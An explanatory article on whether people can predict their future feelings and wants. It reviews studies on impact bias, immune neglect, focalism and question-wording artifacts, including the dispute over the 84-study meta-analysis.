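# Can people accurately predict their own future motivations and feelings?

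## What would it mean to predict one's own feelings and wants accurately?

An affective forecast is a person's prediction of how they will feel at a later time or about a later event. Most large personal decisions depend on at least one. A woman who accepts a job in another city expects to enjoy the work and to miss her friends for a while, and she would probably turn the job down if she expected to be miserable there for years. Psychologists and economists study such predictions by comparing them with the feelings people report once the event has happened. Wilson and Gilbert (2003) argued in *Affective Forecasting* that people often want to know about future events, such as whether they will marry or what a share will be worth, because they think the answer will affect their happiness.

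In this literature, affect means how good or bad a person feels. It includes both emotions about something, such as anger at a landlord, and moods about nothing in particular.

### Feelings, wants and actions

A want is a pull towards something, and a preference is a want that involves a comparison. Someone who prefers the new city to the old one wants it more, or is disposed to choose it. Predicting a want, a feeling, and an action are three different tasks. The woman with the job offer might correctly predict that she will be lonely in November but be wrong that she will want to move back, because the work absorbs her. Or she might correctly predict that she will stay but misjudge how staying will feel. Researchers who study reward separate wanting, the pull towards a thing, from liking, the pleasure it gives when obtained, because one can occur without the other.

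Wilson and Gilbert describe an experiment in which people wrongly predicted what they would want. Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto gave museum visitors an 11-question trivia quiz and offered them either a candy bar or the answers as payment. Of the visitors who chose before taking the quiz, 79% took the candy bar. Of those who chose afterwards, when they were curious about the answers, only 40% did. A third group predicted before the quiz what they would want after it, and 62% of them named the candy bar. So people expected the quiz to change what they wanted, but by less than half as much as it did. They may well have known that they would be curious, but they underestimated how much their curiosity would make them want the answers.

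In a study by Woodzicka and LaFrance, women mispredicted both how they would feel and what they would do. Those who read about a job interview with sexually harassing questions predicted that they would feel mostly anger and very little fear. Sixty-eight percent said they would refuse to answer at least one of the three questions, and 28% said they would confront the interviewer or walk out. Other women then faced the same questions in an actual interview. Their main reaction was fear, and every one of them answered every question. Wilson and Gilbert attribute the gap largely to the forecasters imagining a simpler situation, in which confronting the man would be easy. Another possible explanation comes from dual-process theories, which divide thought into fast automatic processes and slow deliberate ones. People may predict with one kind of process and react with the other.

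### The four parts of a forecast

The women who imagined that interview were at least right that it would feel bad. A forecast of a feeling can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Wilson and Gilbert divide it into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad (its valence), which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last.

People are rarely wrong about whether something will feel good or bad, at least in situations they know something about. Wilson, Gilbert and others had students compete for a hypothetical date in a simulated dating game. Every student who predicted their mood expected to feel better after winning than after losing. Winners did feel better than losers on average, but the predictions exaggerated both the pleasure and the disappointment.

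People can also predict fairly easily which emotion they will feel when the event is simple. Robinson and Clore gave people written descriptions of pictures, and they correctly expected to feel more fear at a snarling wolf than at kissing lovers, and more disgust at a filthy toilet than at the wolf. Mixed feelings may be harder to predict, particularly in the distant future. In a study by Liberman, Sagristano and Trope, descriptions of a good day tomorrow included a chemistry test among the pleasures, but descriptions of a good day a year away did not.

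Whether a study can detect a mistake about which emotion someone will feel depends on what the researchers measure. Some researchers ask about each emotion separately, while others ask only how pleasant or unpleasant the person feels and how worked up. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, found that most recent studies fall in between, with researchers asking about several emotions and then averaging the answers into one positive and one negative score. Because anger and fear both count as negative, a woman who predicted anger but felt fear could be scored as an accurate forecaster.

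Strength and duration are harder to distinguish. A feeling rises after an event, peaks and then fades, and a forecaster can misjudge how fast it rises, how strong it gets or how fast it fades. Suppose football fans are less happy the day after a win than they predicted. They may have overestimated the thrill at the final whistle, or judged it correctly but expected it to last too long. A single measurement the next day can't distinguish these two errors. Wilson and Gilbert therefore use one broad term, impact bias, for any overestimate of how strongly or how long an event will affect a person's feelings.

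When people make decisions, how long a feeling will last often matters most. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues illustrated this with marriage and divorce. Nearly everyone knows that marriage is joyous and divorce anguishing, but whether to commit to either also depends on how long one expects the joy or anguish to last. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) similarly argued that deciding what to work for requires predicting how strong and lasting the reward will be, as well as whether it will be pleasant. Most people would accept two months of loneliness in a new city for a good job, but five years of loneliness would be a reason to stay at home.

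### Four kinds of utility

Economists have their own word for what a person gets out of an outcome, utility, and it has carried more than one meaning. For Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century it meant pleasure and pain. In modern economics it usually means the weight that an outcome has in a person's decisions, which economists infer from choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separated these meanings and added two more. Applied to the job in another city, they come out as follows:

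- Decision utility is how much the job counts when the woman chooses. Researchers infer it from what she picks, or from what she would pay or give up. It is the economist's counterpart of a preference.
- Predicted utility is what she believes the job will feel like. This is her affective forecast.
- Experienced utility is how good or bad life there feels while she is living it. Its building block is instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a single moment.
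- Remembered utility is how good or bad she judges the period to have been when she looks back.

The paper treats looking back as a second way of reporting experienced utility, alongside reporting it in the moment. But the two reports differ often enough that it helps to use "experienced" only for the feeling at the time.

To illustrate how choices can fail to reflect experience, they describe a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock each time, so the next morning he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility.

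People with normal memories make a milder version of this mistake. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter let the water warm by one degree. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one plus some extra. When asked which they would repeat, 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer trial, as did 65% of a further 37 people. Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by a peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moments, and give little weight to its length. The longer trial ended less painfully, so it left a better memory. Patients who had a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital showed the same pattern. Their later judgment of the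 procedure correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average of the discomfort they had reported minute by minute, and at 0.03 with how long the procedure took.

To call the longer trial worse, one needs a rule for adding up moments. Kahneman and colleagues derive one from three assumptions. Adding a neutral stretch of time to an episode changes nothing; making any moment better never makes the whole worse; and swapping one part of an episode for a better part improves the whole. If these hold (with a technical condition on continuity), the total utility of an episode orders episodes by

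total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value zero. In plain words, the total is the area under the curve of feeling, and thirty extra seconds of discomfort can only reduce it.

This leaves it unclear what an accurate forecast should predict. Someone who predicted before the cold-water experiment that they would mind the longer trial less in retrospect would have been right about the memory, but their forecast would have been a poor guide to the pain. Kahneman and colleagues propose experienced utility as the standard only where a separate value judgment makes feelings what matters, and a person may take a job for reasons that have little to do with how it feels.

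### How researchers test a forecast

Researchers in every study have to choose between two kinds of rating. Momentary ratings are people's reports of how they feel right now, usually collected several times a day. Retrospective ratings are their later reports of how they felt over a period or during an event. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered a compromise, the day reconstruction method, in which people go back through a day episode by episode and rate how they felt during each one.

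The most direct test is to have people predict how they will feel after an event, then ask them how they feel once it has happened. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, recruited people at a university hospital and asked each to name a personal event about four weeks away, such as signing for a new home or dinner at a mother-in-law's house. The event had to have a fixed date and a nearly certain outcome, so that a wrong forecast would come from misjudging the feeling rather than from an unexpected result. Participants predicted on a ten-point scale how they would feel shortly after the event, and the researchers phoned them within eight hours of it to ask how they felt. The final sample was 295 people.

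This design measures each person's forecasting error, but making a forecast can change the later rating. People may want to look consistent, or the expectation may alter the experience itself. In one experiment, a hidden camera recorded people watching six cartoons. Those who had heard that earlier viewers found the cartoons very funny laughed more at the three weaker ones than people with no expectations did. Wilson and Gilbert suspect that the effect of forecasting is strongest when the forecast comes right before the event, so a gap of four weeks should reduce it.

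Using separate groups avoids the problem, because the people who go through the event never made a forecast that could colour their reports. One group says how they would feel, the other reports how they do feel, and the researchers compare the averages, as in the dating game and the interview study. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a gap between the averages shows that the forecasters were wrong as a group. But nobody both makes a forecast and goes through the event, so the comparison can't show which individuals were right, or whether those who predicted the most distress would have suffered the most.

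Repeated phone surveys can test predictions about ordinary life rather than dramatic events. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) followed 209 adults in Australia for a week. Nine times a day, participants rated on their phones how peaceful, excited, sad, anxious and so on they felt "right now", from 0 to 100. Every evening they predicted the same feelings for the next day, then rated how they had felt overall during the day just ending. With many forecasts and ratings per person, researchers can check whether the days a person expects to be better turn out better, which they can't do with one forecast and one outcome. But a forecast for "tomorrow" doesn't show which events the person had in mind, and participants skipped more than a quarter of the daytime surveys, perhaps the ones that arrived at bad moments. In a second study, 69 people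 named each morning the thing they least looked forward to that day. This ties the forecast to an event, but they rated the event only in the evening, from memory.

Whether a forecast appears accurate can depend on which rating it is compared with. In the Australian study, the same forecasts of negative affect matched the evening ratings almost exactly but were about six points above the average of the momentary ratings. The match with the evening ratings does not establish that the forecasts were accurate. Moeck and colleagues suggest that people draw on memory both when they predict a day and when they sum it up afterwards, in which case the two could agree and both misrepresent how the day felt.

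All of these measures are self-reports, including the momentary ones. Two findings give some reason to trust them. In a version of the dating game, forecasters and actual losers could each choose a dose of a supposedly mood-lifting herbal drug. Forecasters chose larger doses than the losers did, in line with their ratings. In the colonoscopy research, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients who gave no ratings during the procedure, and the peak-end average of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. But a person may still use the scale differently when forecasting a feeling than when reporting it, so that a forecast of 80 and a report of 60 describe much the same feeling.

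### Absolute and relative accuracy

How much that last worry matters depends on the kind of accuracy. Absolute accuracy is how close the predicted level of a feeling is to the level later reported, and researchers usually measure it by subtracting reports from forecasts. Relative accuracy is how well higher predictions go with higher later reports, whatever the gap in level. Researchers usually measure it with a correlation, which runs from −1 (perfectly reversed order) to +1 (perfectly matched, apart from level and spread).

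This example uses invented numbers to show how far the two can differ. Suppose five people forecast how happy they will be, on a scale from 0 to 100, at a party on Saturday and at work on Tuesday.

| Person | Party: forecast | Party: report | Work: forecast | Work: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 30 | 52 | 48 |
| Ben | 60 | 40 | 51 | 49 |
| Carla | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Dev | 80 | 60 | 49 | 51 |
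| Eva | 90 | 70 | 48 | 52 |

Everyone's forecast for the party is 20 points too high, so absolute accuracy is poor, but the order is exactly right and the correlation is +1, so relative accuracy is perfect. The table would look the same if all five had predicted their feelings correctly but gave the same feeling a rating 20 points lower after the party than before it. For the working day, the forecasts miss by only 2.4 points on average, which is excellent absolute accuracy, but the order is reversed and the correlation is −1. The five working days were so alike that errors of a few points were enough to reverse the ranking. The overestimates and underestimates also cancel, so a researcher who reported only the average difference would find no error.

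The rows could also be five days in one person's life. Relative accuracy would then mean knowing which of one's own days will be better, rather than which people will be happier. Both kinds are useful. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, the psychologist Samuel Gosling illustrated the use of comparing people with an HIV clinic where most clients who test positive are less upset than they had expected. The clinic can still use clients' forecasts to find those who will be most upset and prepare them.

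The woman with the job offer needs to rank her own two options, so it doesn't help her much to know that people who expect to be happy tend to be happier than people who don't. Surveys that follow one person over many days are closer to her problem, but they compare days that person has lived through, and she will live through only one of the two moves. If the new job also pays a third less, she needs to know both which city would make her happier and roughly how much happier she would be, which requires absolute accuracy too.

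## Why did psychologists conclude that people misjudge their future feelings?

Most of the evidence that people misjudge their future feelings concerns impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect them. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) reported six studies of this error. The first three tested for it in ordinary life, and the other three were experiments meant to isolate one of its causes.

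### Break-ups, tenure and an election

In the first study, students at the University of Texas rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a break-up also predicted their happiness two months after one, averaging 3.89. Students whose relationship had ended within the last two months rated their happiness at 5.42 on average, no lower than students who had never had a break-up. But many of the forecasters may have imagined their partner leaving them, while some of the students who had been through a break-up had ended the relationship themselves.

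Gilbert and colleagues then studied tenure, a permanent university post, because hardly anyone wants to be denied it. Thirty-three assistant professors in the liberal arts predicted how happy they would be at various times after getting tenure and after being denied it. Sixty-seven people who had been through the decision in the previous ten years reported how happy they were.

For the election study, a researcher stopped 57 people leaving a polling station in 1994, when George Bush was running against Ann Richards for governor of Texas. The voters predicted how happy they would be a month later if Bush won and if Richards won. Bush won, and a month later the researchers reached 25 of the voters by phone and asked how happy they were, without mentioning the earlier survey.

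| Outcome | Average forecast (1–7) | Average report (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Got tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Failed to get tenure, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Got tenure, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Failed to get tenure, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Own candidate won, one month later | 4.90 | 4.40 |
| Own candidate lost, one month later | 4.07 | 5.33 |

The assistant professors were about right for the later years. In the first five years, though, people without tenure were happier than the assistant professors had predicted, and people with tenure were less happy. This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Only seven people in the study had failed to get tenure within the previous five years. Those seven may also have minded less than most people would, since the people who would be most miserable without tenure have the most reason to work for it.

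The election study avoids that last problem because the same people made the forecasts and the reports. Richards's supporters expected to be less happy than they had been on election day (4.07 against 5.00), but they turned out to be about as happy as before. Bush's supporters were close to right. The sample was tiny, though, with 15 Richards supporters and ten Bush supporters. (The article's text gives these two numbers the other way round, but whole-number ratings from ten people can't average 4.07.)

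*Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) describes a follow-up around the 1996 presidential election, in which people overestimated their reactions to good news as well as bad. Democrats expected to be substantially happier in the week after a Clinton victory, but they were no happier. Republicans expected to be substantially less happy, but they were only slightly less happy.

### Explaining bad news away

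In the first three studies of 1998, people exaggerated the effects of bad events much more than those of good ones. The pooled effect size, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.4 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones. Gilbert and colleagues thought this was because people respond to bad events by finding excuses, blaming someone else or deciding that they never really wanted the thing. They called these habits a psychological immune system, and the failure to foresee their effect immune neglect. There were hints of this in the election study. A month after the vote, Richards's supporters had raised their rating of Bush as a governor from 2.93 to 3.60 out of 7, although he hadn't taken office yet and they hadn't expected to change their minds.

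A simpler explanation for the asymmetry may be that losing a partner or a job is a bigger event than gaining one, so people reasonably expect the effect to last longer. The researchers therefore tested immune neglect directly by varying how easily people could explain a disappointment away. If people foresee their own excuses, they should expect to recover faster when a good excuse is available.

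Researchers told female students that they could earn $25 by trying out products and advertisements if they passed a screening. Each applicant read her answers to 15 questions into a microphone. Half believed that one business student was listening and would decide alone, based on questions that had little to do with the job. The other half believed that three business students were listening to answers to clearly relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if all three independently judged her unfit. Some applicants then predicted how happy they would be immediately after a rejection and ten minutes later, before every applicant received a rejection letter.

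Under both procedures, the forecasters expected their happiness to fall by about two points on a ten-point scale and stay there for the full ten minutes. When the letter came, their happiness fell by 0.68 points after the fair procedure and 0.40 after the unfair one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten minutes later, the women rejected by the panel were still 1.26 points below their starting level, while those rejected by a single student had returned to theirs. The women hadn't predicted that having a good excuse would make them feel better. Applicants who made no forecasts reported similar feelings, so forecasting hadn't distorted the reports.

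This supports immune neglect but leaves much of the error unexplained. The women felt far better than they had predicted as soon as they read the letter, before they had much time to find excuses. If immune neglect were the main cause, the gap between forecast and feeling should have grown over the ten minutes. It grew only from 1.70 to 1.90 points after the unfair decision, and shrank from 1.43 to 0.74 after the fair one. The overall test for the predicted pattern wasn't statistically significant, so the conclusion rests on planned comparisons between particular groups. Gilbert and colleagues accept that other causes may have contributed, and claim only that immune neglect was one of them.

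Two companion experiments followed the same logic. In one, which other researchers have since re-run, students read a newspaper story about a child's accidental death, with details that made it easier or harder to blame the carers. In the other, students received a disappointing description of their own personality. Five minutes later, those with a high opinion of themselves were happier if they believed a computer program had produced the description (5.31 out of 7) than if they believed two experienced clinicians had (3.80). Forecasters didn't expect the source to make this difference. But two of the four groups in that comparison had only five members each.

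People readily notice other people's excuses, so it is odd that they overlook their own. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that they do so because preparing an excuse in advance would make success less enjoyable. An applicant who tells herself that jobs like this one are easy to find will be less disappointed if she fails, but also less pleased if she succeeds.

### Everything else that will be happening

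Immune neglect can't explain why Democrats overestimated how happy Clinton's victory would make them. Wilson and colleagues proposed that errors about good events come from focalism, which means basing a prediction on one event and neglecting everything else that will be on one's mind. A football fan who imagines the Monday after a big win pictures himself still celebrating and overlooks the lecture at nine and the essay due on Tuesday.

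One or two months before a game between two Virginia universities, the researchers asked 88 fans to predict how happy they would be on the day of the game and the days after. About half first filled in a seemingly unrelated questionnaire about how they would spend one day shortly after the game. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as going to class and eating meals, and wrote down what they expected to be doing in each of the 24 hours. These fans predicted milder reactions for the days after the game than the others did, and they expected to think about the game less.

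Psychologists were probably right that people misjudge their future feelings. In a later season, researchers asked fans on Mondays or Tuesdays how happy they were, and asked some of them what they had been thinking about. Fans weren't reliably happier after a win than after a loss, and only three of 283 answers about their thoughts mentioned Saturday's game. These later fans weren't asked to think about football before rating their happiness, so the way the questions were asked may explain some of the gap between predicted and reported happiness. Researchers still dispute this.

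Only one small experiment tested whether the diary makes people's own forecasts more accurate. In it, 27 fans predicted two months ahead how they would feel after a game that their team went on to win. On a nine-point scale, the group without the diary expected to be 1.43 points happier the day after the game than at the start of the study, but were 0.14 points less happy. The diary group expected to be 0.08 points happier, but were 0.54 points less happy. The diary was therefore associated with a smaller error, about 0.6 points instead of 1.6, though with so few people the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. The diary group had also started out happier (7.46 against 6.71), which left them less room to predict a rise.

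Wilson and colleagues think the diary works by reminding people that they will be distracted. In another experiment, students imagined a fatal accident in space and predicted how they would feel. A diary of neutral activities such as cooking moderated their forecasts about as much as a diary that also included pleasant and unpleasant ones. If the effect came from expecting other emotions to cancel out the sadness, the neutral diary should have moderated the forecasts less.

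Sevdalis and Harvey (2009), in *Reducing the impact bias in judgments of post-decisional affect*, proposed instead that any task that interrupts people while they are judging a feeling will weaken their rating of it. They asked 96 London students to recall a decision they regretted. Average regret was 4.31 out of 5 among students who rated it straight away, 3.69 among those who first listed what else had been happening at the time, and 3.59 among those who first solved easy anagrams. In a further experiment, students who filled in mood questionnaires also reported less regret. The anagrams can't have reminded anyone of distractions, so the drop can occur without such reminders. But these students were rating past decisions, and they did the extra task after calling the decision to mind. The football fans filled in their diary before answering any questions about the coming game, so it is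 less clear what the diary would have interrupted.

Focalism could also mislead someone considering a move to a sunnier place. For *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life on a scale from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. After adjustment for demographic differences, the students' own satisfaction differed by only 0.01 points between the regions. But Midwesterners expected a student like themselves to be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than in the Midwest, and Californians expected a gap of 0.64.

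The students were right that Californians are more satisfied with their climate than Midwesterners are with theirs, by 2.35 points. But they overestimated how much climate would affect satisfaction with life as a whole. When Schkade and Kahneman controlled for expected satisfaction with winter weather, the expected advantage of living in California disappeared. Controlling for expected satisfaction with job prospects or personal safety didn't remove it.

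These students were judging someone else's life, and a person with an actual job offer may think harder about her friends and working hours. But focalism also appears in forecasts about one's own life. A 2022 review by the Happier Lives Institute describes a study by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert of students who were about to be randomly assigned to university dormitories. The students predicted that a dormitory's physical features would affect their happiness more than its social life would, though when asked directly, they said social life was more important. The dormitories differed more in their physical features than in their social life, and the students gave most weight to what distinguished the options.

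### Making sense of what happened

Distraction can't fully explain why feelings fade, because people also react less strongly over time when they do think about an event. Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *Explaining Away*, describe a sequence of attending, reacting, explaining and adapting. A woman learns that she has won a prize for fiction. The news is important to her and unexpected, so it holds her attention and she is thrilled. She then works out why she won and what it means for her plans and her idea of herself. Once she has, the prize becomes an ordinary fact about her life, and she thinks of it less often and feels less when she does.

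*Explaining Away* cites evidence that bereaved people who can't make sense of their loss think about it more and recover more slowly. This is only a correlation, and recovering well may itself make it easier to find sense in what happened. The account also differs from immune neglect, because understanding an event should dull pleasure as well as pain. The paper therefore predicts that uncertainty will make good feelings last longer, although nearly all the earlier tests had concerned bad events. If the account is right, people who forecast how they will feel in the year after winning a prize are likely to go wrong by imagining the prize as new, when they will be used to it for most of that year.

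People may also come to like an outcome more when they can't undo it. Gilbert and Ebert had photography students make prints of two of their pictures and give one away. Some students had to make a final choice at once, while others could swap prints during the next few days. Those who made a final choice ended up liking their print more than those who could swap. Students who only predicted how they would feel didn't expect this difference, and most students given a choice between the two arrangements preferred to be able to swap. This looks like another case of immune neglect, since the students with a final choice had a reason to find merits in their print, much as Richards's supporters had a reason to find merits in Bush.

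The Happier Lives Institute's review includes a medical parallel. Smith and colleagues studied patients with an ostomy, a bowel operation that can sometimes be reversed later. Those whose operation was reversible were less satisfied with their lives than those whose operation was permanent. The study did not randomly assign patients, so other differences between the groups could explain the result. But waiting for a reversal may itself make it harder to adapt to life with an ostomy.

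### Drawing on the wrong memories

The explanations so far concern what people leave out when they imagine an event, but what they include can also be wrong. In *Why the brain talks to itself*, Gilbert and Wilson (2009) describe forecasting as a kind of preview in which people simulate the event, notice how the simulation makes them feel, and take that feeling as their prediction. Memories are an obvious source for the simulation, but the first ones that come to mind may be unusual.

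Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson asked some passengers at an underground station to recall any time they had missed a train, and others to recall the worst time. The two groups described equally bad experiences, but those free to recall any occasion predicted that they would feel worse if they missed their train that day. They seem to have mistaken an exceptional memory for a typical one, while the passengers asked for the worst occasion knew that it was exceptional and allowed for that.

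This is one reason experience doesn't correct the error. A commuter may have missed dozens of trains, but most of those mornings were too dull to remember. The 1998 paper similarly argues that people remember their past emotions too poorly to correct their general beliefs about feelings. For example, North Americans greatly overestimate how much distress women feel before menstruation.

### When people expect too little

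Besides exaggerating their future feelings, people can misjudge which experience they will enjoy most. Epley and Schroeder asked commuters on Chicago trains and buses to either talk to a stranger, sit alone or do whatever they normally did. Those who talked had the most pleasant journeys. Other commuters, who only imagined the three kinds of journey, expected talking to be the least pleasant. In later experiments on London-area trains, Schroeder, Lyons and Epley again found that commuters who talked to a stranger enjoyed the journey more.

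These forecasters misjudged how strong their feelings would be and also ranked the options in the wrong order, a kind of mistake that changes what people do. Epley and Schroeder attribute this mistake largely to a false belief about other people. Commuters think the person in the next seat doesn't want to talk, and because hardly anyone starts a conversation, they rarely find out otherwise.

Buechel, Zhang and Morewedge proposed a theory of when people overestimate how strongly they will feel and when they underestimate it. They argued that forecasters pay close attention to features such as how large an event is, how long it lasts, how likely it is and how far away it is, because imagining an event isn't very absorbing, and that living through the event is more absorbing and leaves less attention for those features. For example, someone who has just won a small prize is busy enjoying the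 win, and is less aware than a forecaster would be that the prize is small.

If so, people should overestimate the effect of events whose features suggest a strong reaction, and underestimate the effect of events whose features suggest a weak one. The researchers found both errors. People overestimated how happy they would be to win a larger prize that they didn't expect to win, and underestimated how happy they would be to win a smaller prize that they did expect to win. They also overestimated their reaction to a long, unpleasant video about something close in time, and underestimated their reaction to a short one about something remote.

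The theory suggests that the early studies mostly found exaggeration because tenure decisions, break-ups and elections are all large events. Those studies don't show that people also exaggerate their reactions to small pleasures. The theory can explain why the Chicago commuters expected little from a short conversation, but not why they expected to enjoy silence more.

### Do exaggerated forecasts help people?

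Some psychologists have suggested that exaggerating future feelings is useful. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a student who tells herself that failing tomorrow's algebra test will doom her to poverty and despair, so she skips a party to study. A pessimistic forecast may also prepare people for bad news and leave them pleasantly surprised. Optimistic forecasts are enjoyable in themselves.

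Morewedge and Buechel tested the idea that people exaggerate their future feelings to motivate themselves. Their participants made more extreme forecasts when they could still influence an outcome than when it had already been decided but they didn't know the result. In another experiment, the researchers led some participants to make more extreme forecasts about an outcome, and those participants then worked harder for it.

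But motivation can't be the only cause. The Texas voters made their predictions after they had voted, and the job applicants made theirs after they had recorded all their answers. Neither group could still affect the outcome, yet both expected to feel much worse than they did. Motivation also can't easily explain why the applicants expected to feel just as bad after an unfair rejection as after a fair one.

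Even when exaggeration makes people work harder, it helps them only if they are working for the right thing. Focalism can lead them to choose the wrong thing because it favours options with one conspicuous advantage. If people instead exaggerated the pleasure of every option by the same amount, they would still choose the best one and would pursue it with more energy. Schkade and Kahneman think it likely that some people move to California because they mistakenly believe it will make them happier. An exaggerated forecast might help these people find a job there and pay for the move, but it wouldn't make them any happier once they arrived.

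## How large are the errors when they are measured carefully?

Much of the evidence for impact bias comes from one procedure. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time after it. Later they ask how happy people are, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that many people misunderstand the first question. A voter who has just imagined her candidate losing takes it to mean how she will feel about the result, and predicts misery. When a researcher asks a month later how happy she is these days, she thinks about her life as a whole and gives a cheerful answer, even though she may feel as bad about the result as she predicted.

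People's answers can differ a great deal depending on whether they are asked how they feel in general or how they feel about a particular event. Levine and colleagues cite a study by Whalen and others in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries over several days, a few months before and a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The diaries showed no change in ongoing emotion, but when the researchers asked about the attacks, the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

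People who show focalism understand that the question is about their general mood, but wrongly expect the event to dominate it. Misreading the question is a different mistake, because people who make it never predict their general mood at all.

### An election and an exam

Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, students in California, Texas and Washington, DC predicted how happy they would be a few days after the vote if Barack Obama won and if John McCain won. Levine and colleagues analysed the answers of the 394 students who preferred one of the two candidates. Half the students predicted how happy they would be in general, and half predicted how happy they would be about the result. After Obama won, half of each group reported how happy they were in general, and the other half reported how happy they were about his election.

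The wording of the forecast question made almost no difference to the predictions. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 for general happiness and 7.50 for happiness about the result, while McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. How accurate these forecasts appeared depended heavily on the wording of the later question. The errors below are in Hedges's g, which divides the gap between forecasts and reports by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Among students who reported their general happiness, both camps had exaggerated, Obama's supporters by 0.48 and McCain's by 1.44. Among students who reported how they felt about the result, McCain's supporters had been almost exactly right (0.05), and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted (0.17). The correlation between forecast and report was .30 with the general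 question and .89 with the specific one.

Part of that .89 comes from pooling the two camps. Most of Obama's supporters correctly expected to be pleased and most of McCain's to be displeased, so students could predict fairly well just by knowing which side they were on. The paper doesn't give a correlation for each camp, but its averages and spreads allow a rough estimate. Even if no student could tell whether they would react more or less strongly than others on their own side, pooling would produce a correlation between .5 and .6. To reach .89, the correlation within the camps would have to be around .75, so pooling probably doesn't account for most of the figure.

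It is harder to rule out that the specific question measures an attitude. Levine and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling students that the question was about the emotion they were experiencing right now. But a McCain supporter could still choose a low number because she disapproved of the result, while feeling little at that moment. Her opinion of Obama had probably changed little in three weeks, so her forecast and her report would agree even if she had no insight into her feelings.

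The researchers ran a similar study on exam grades with 181 psychology students, of whom 140 got a lower grade than they had expected. Among these 140, students who answered the usual question predicted a general happiness of 4.42 out of 9 for the week after a low grade, but later reported 6.36. Other students first answered two short questions, about how happy they would be with the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clearer that the next question was about their general happiness. They predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of 0.63 points compared with 1.94 in the first group. These students were also nearly right about their feelings towards the low grade itself, predicting 4.34 and reporting 4.04.

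Individual students made larger errors than these averages suggest. The correlation between predicted and reported feelings about the grade was only .31. Levine and colleagues point out that a grade "lower than expected" could be a slight disappointment or a fail, and that students made a single forecast for all such grades. This may well explain the low correlation, but people outside experiments also rarely know exactly how bad the news will be.

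Some of the error may come from people misreading the question, but it is unclear how much. In a separate survey, 75% of students who had just predicted their general happiness after an election said they had taken the question to be about moments when the result came to mind. They predicted 7.74 on average, against 7.04 for students who thought it was about most of the day. In a survey about exam grades, the two extra questions raised students' forecasts for a low grade from 3.48 to 4.94. But by the researchers' own analysis, how students said they had read the question accounted for only 0.14 points of that 1.46-point rise. Asking people afterwards what they thought a question meant is a crude measure, so 0.14 may be too low. Still, the extra questions may have raised forecasts largely in some other way, for example by making students consider how much a grade affects a week.

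### The argument over 84 studies

Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 studies published up to the end of 2010, with 9,870 participants. They sorted the studies by whether the later question named the event, and by whether researchers asked it immediately or after a delay, even of a few minutes. Overall, people overestimated the strength of their feelings by a g of 0.55, but the error varied widely with the question.

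Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted their claim, classified studies badly, and coded some wrongly. They also objected to averaging across conditions that the original researchers had designed to produce opposite effects. Some experiments include a group that does something meant to reduce the bias, and counting that group makes people look more accurate than they normally are. *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) quotes the effects that Wilson and Gilbert recalculated for the two kinds of specific question.

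| Later question | Timing | g in the 2012 analysis (95% interval) | Wilson and Gilbert's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | After a delay | 0.80 (0.65 to 0.95) | – |
| Feelings in general | Immediately | 0.16 (−0.03 to 0.36) | – |
| Feelings about the event | After a delay | 0.37 (−0.04 to 0.78) | 0.53 |
| Feelings about the event | Immediately | −0.01 (−0.28 to 0.26) | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |

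Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an exaggeration. In a study by Wirtz and others, students overestimated both the good and the bad feelings they would have on their spring break. These errors cancel out if a holiday is treated as a good event, but Wilson and Gilbert counted both as exaggerations. Levine and colleagues replied that it wasn't legitimate to recode this one study and leave the many other mixed events in the analysis alone. When they accepted Wilson and Gilbert's other changes to the studies with immediate, specific questions, the error for delayed, general questions was still significantly larger.

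So the finding that the later question matters holds up against the criticism. It is less clear whether people make any error when the question names the event. Levine and colleagues treated the 0.37 as no reliable error because its interval includes zero, but the interval, which is based on only seven studies, also reaches 0.78, almost as large as the error for delayed general questions. In their rejoinder, they warn that a significance test on so few studies is unstable. That is a fair point against Wilson and Gilbert's 0.53, but it is equally a reason not to read the 0.37 as zero.

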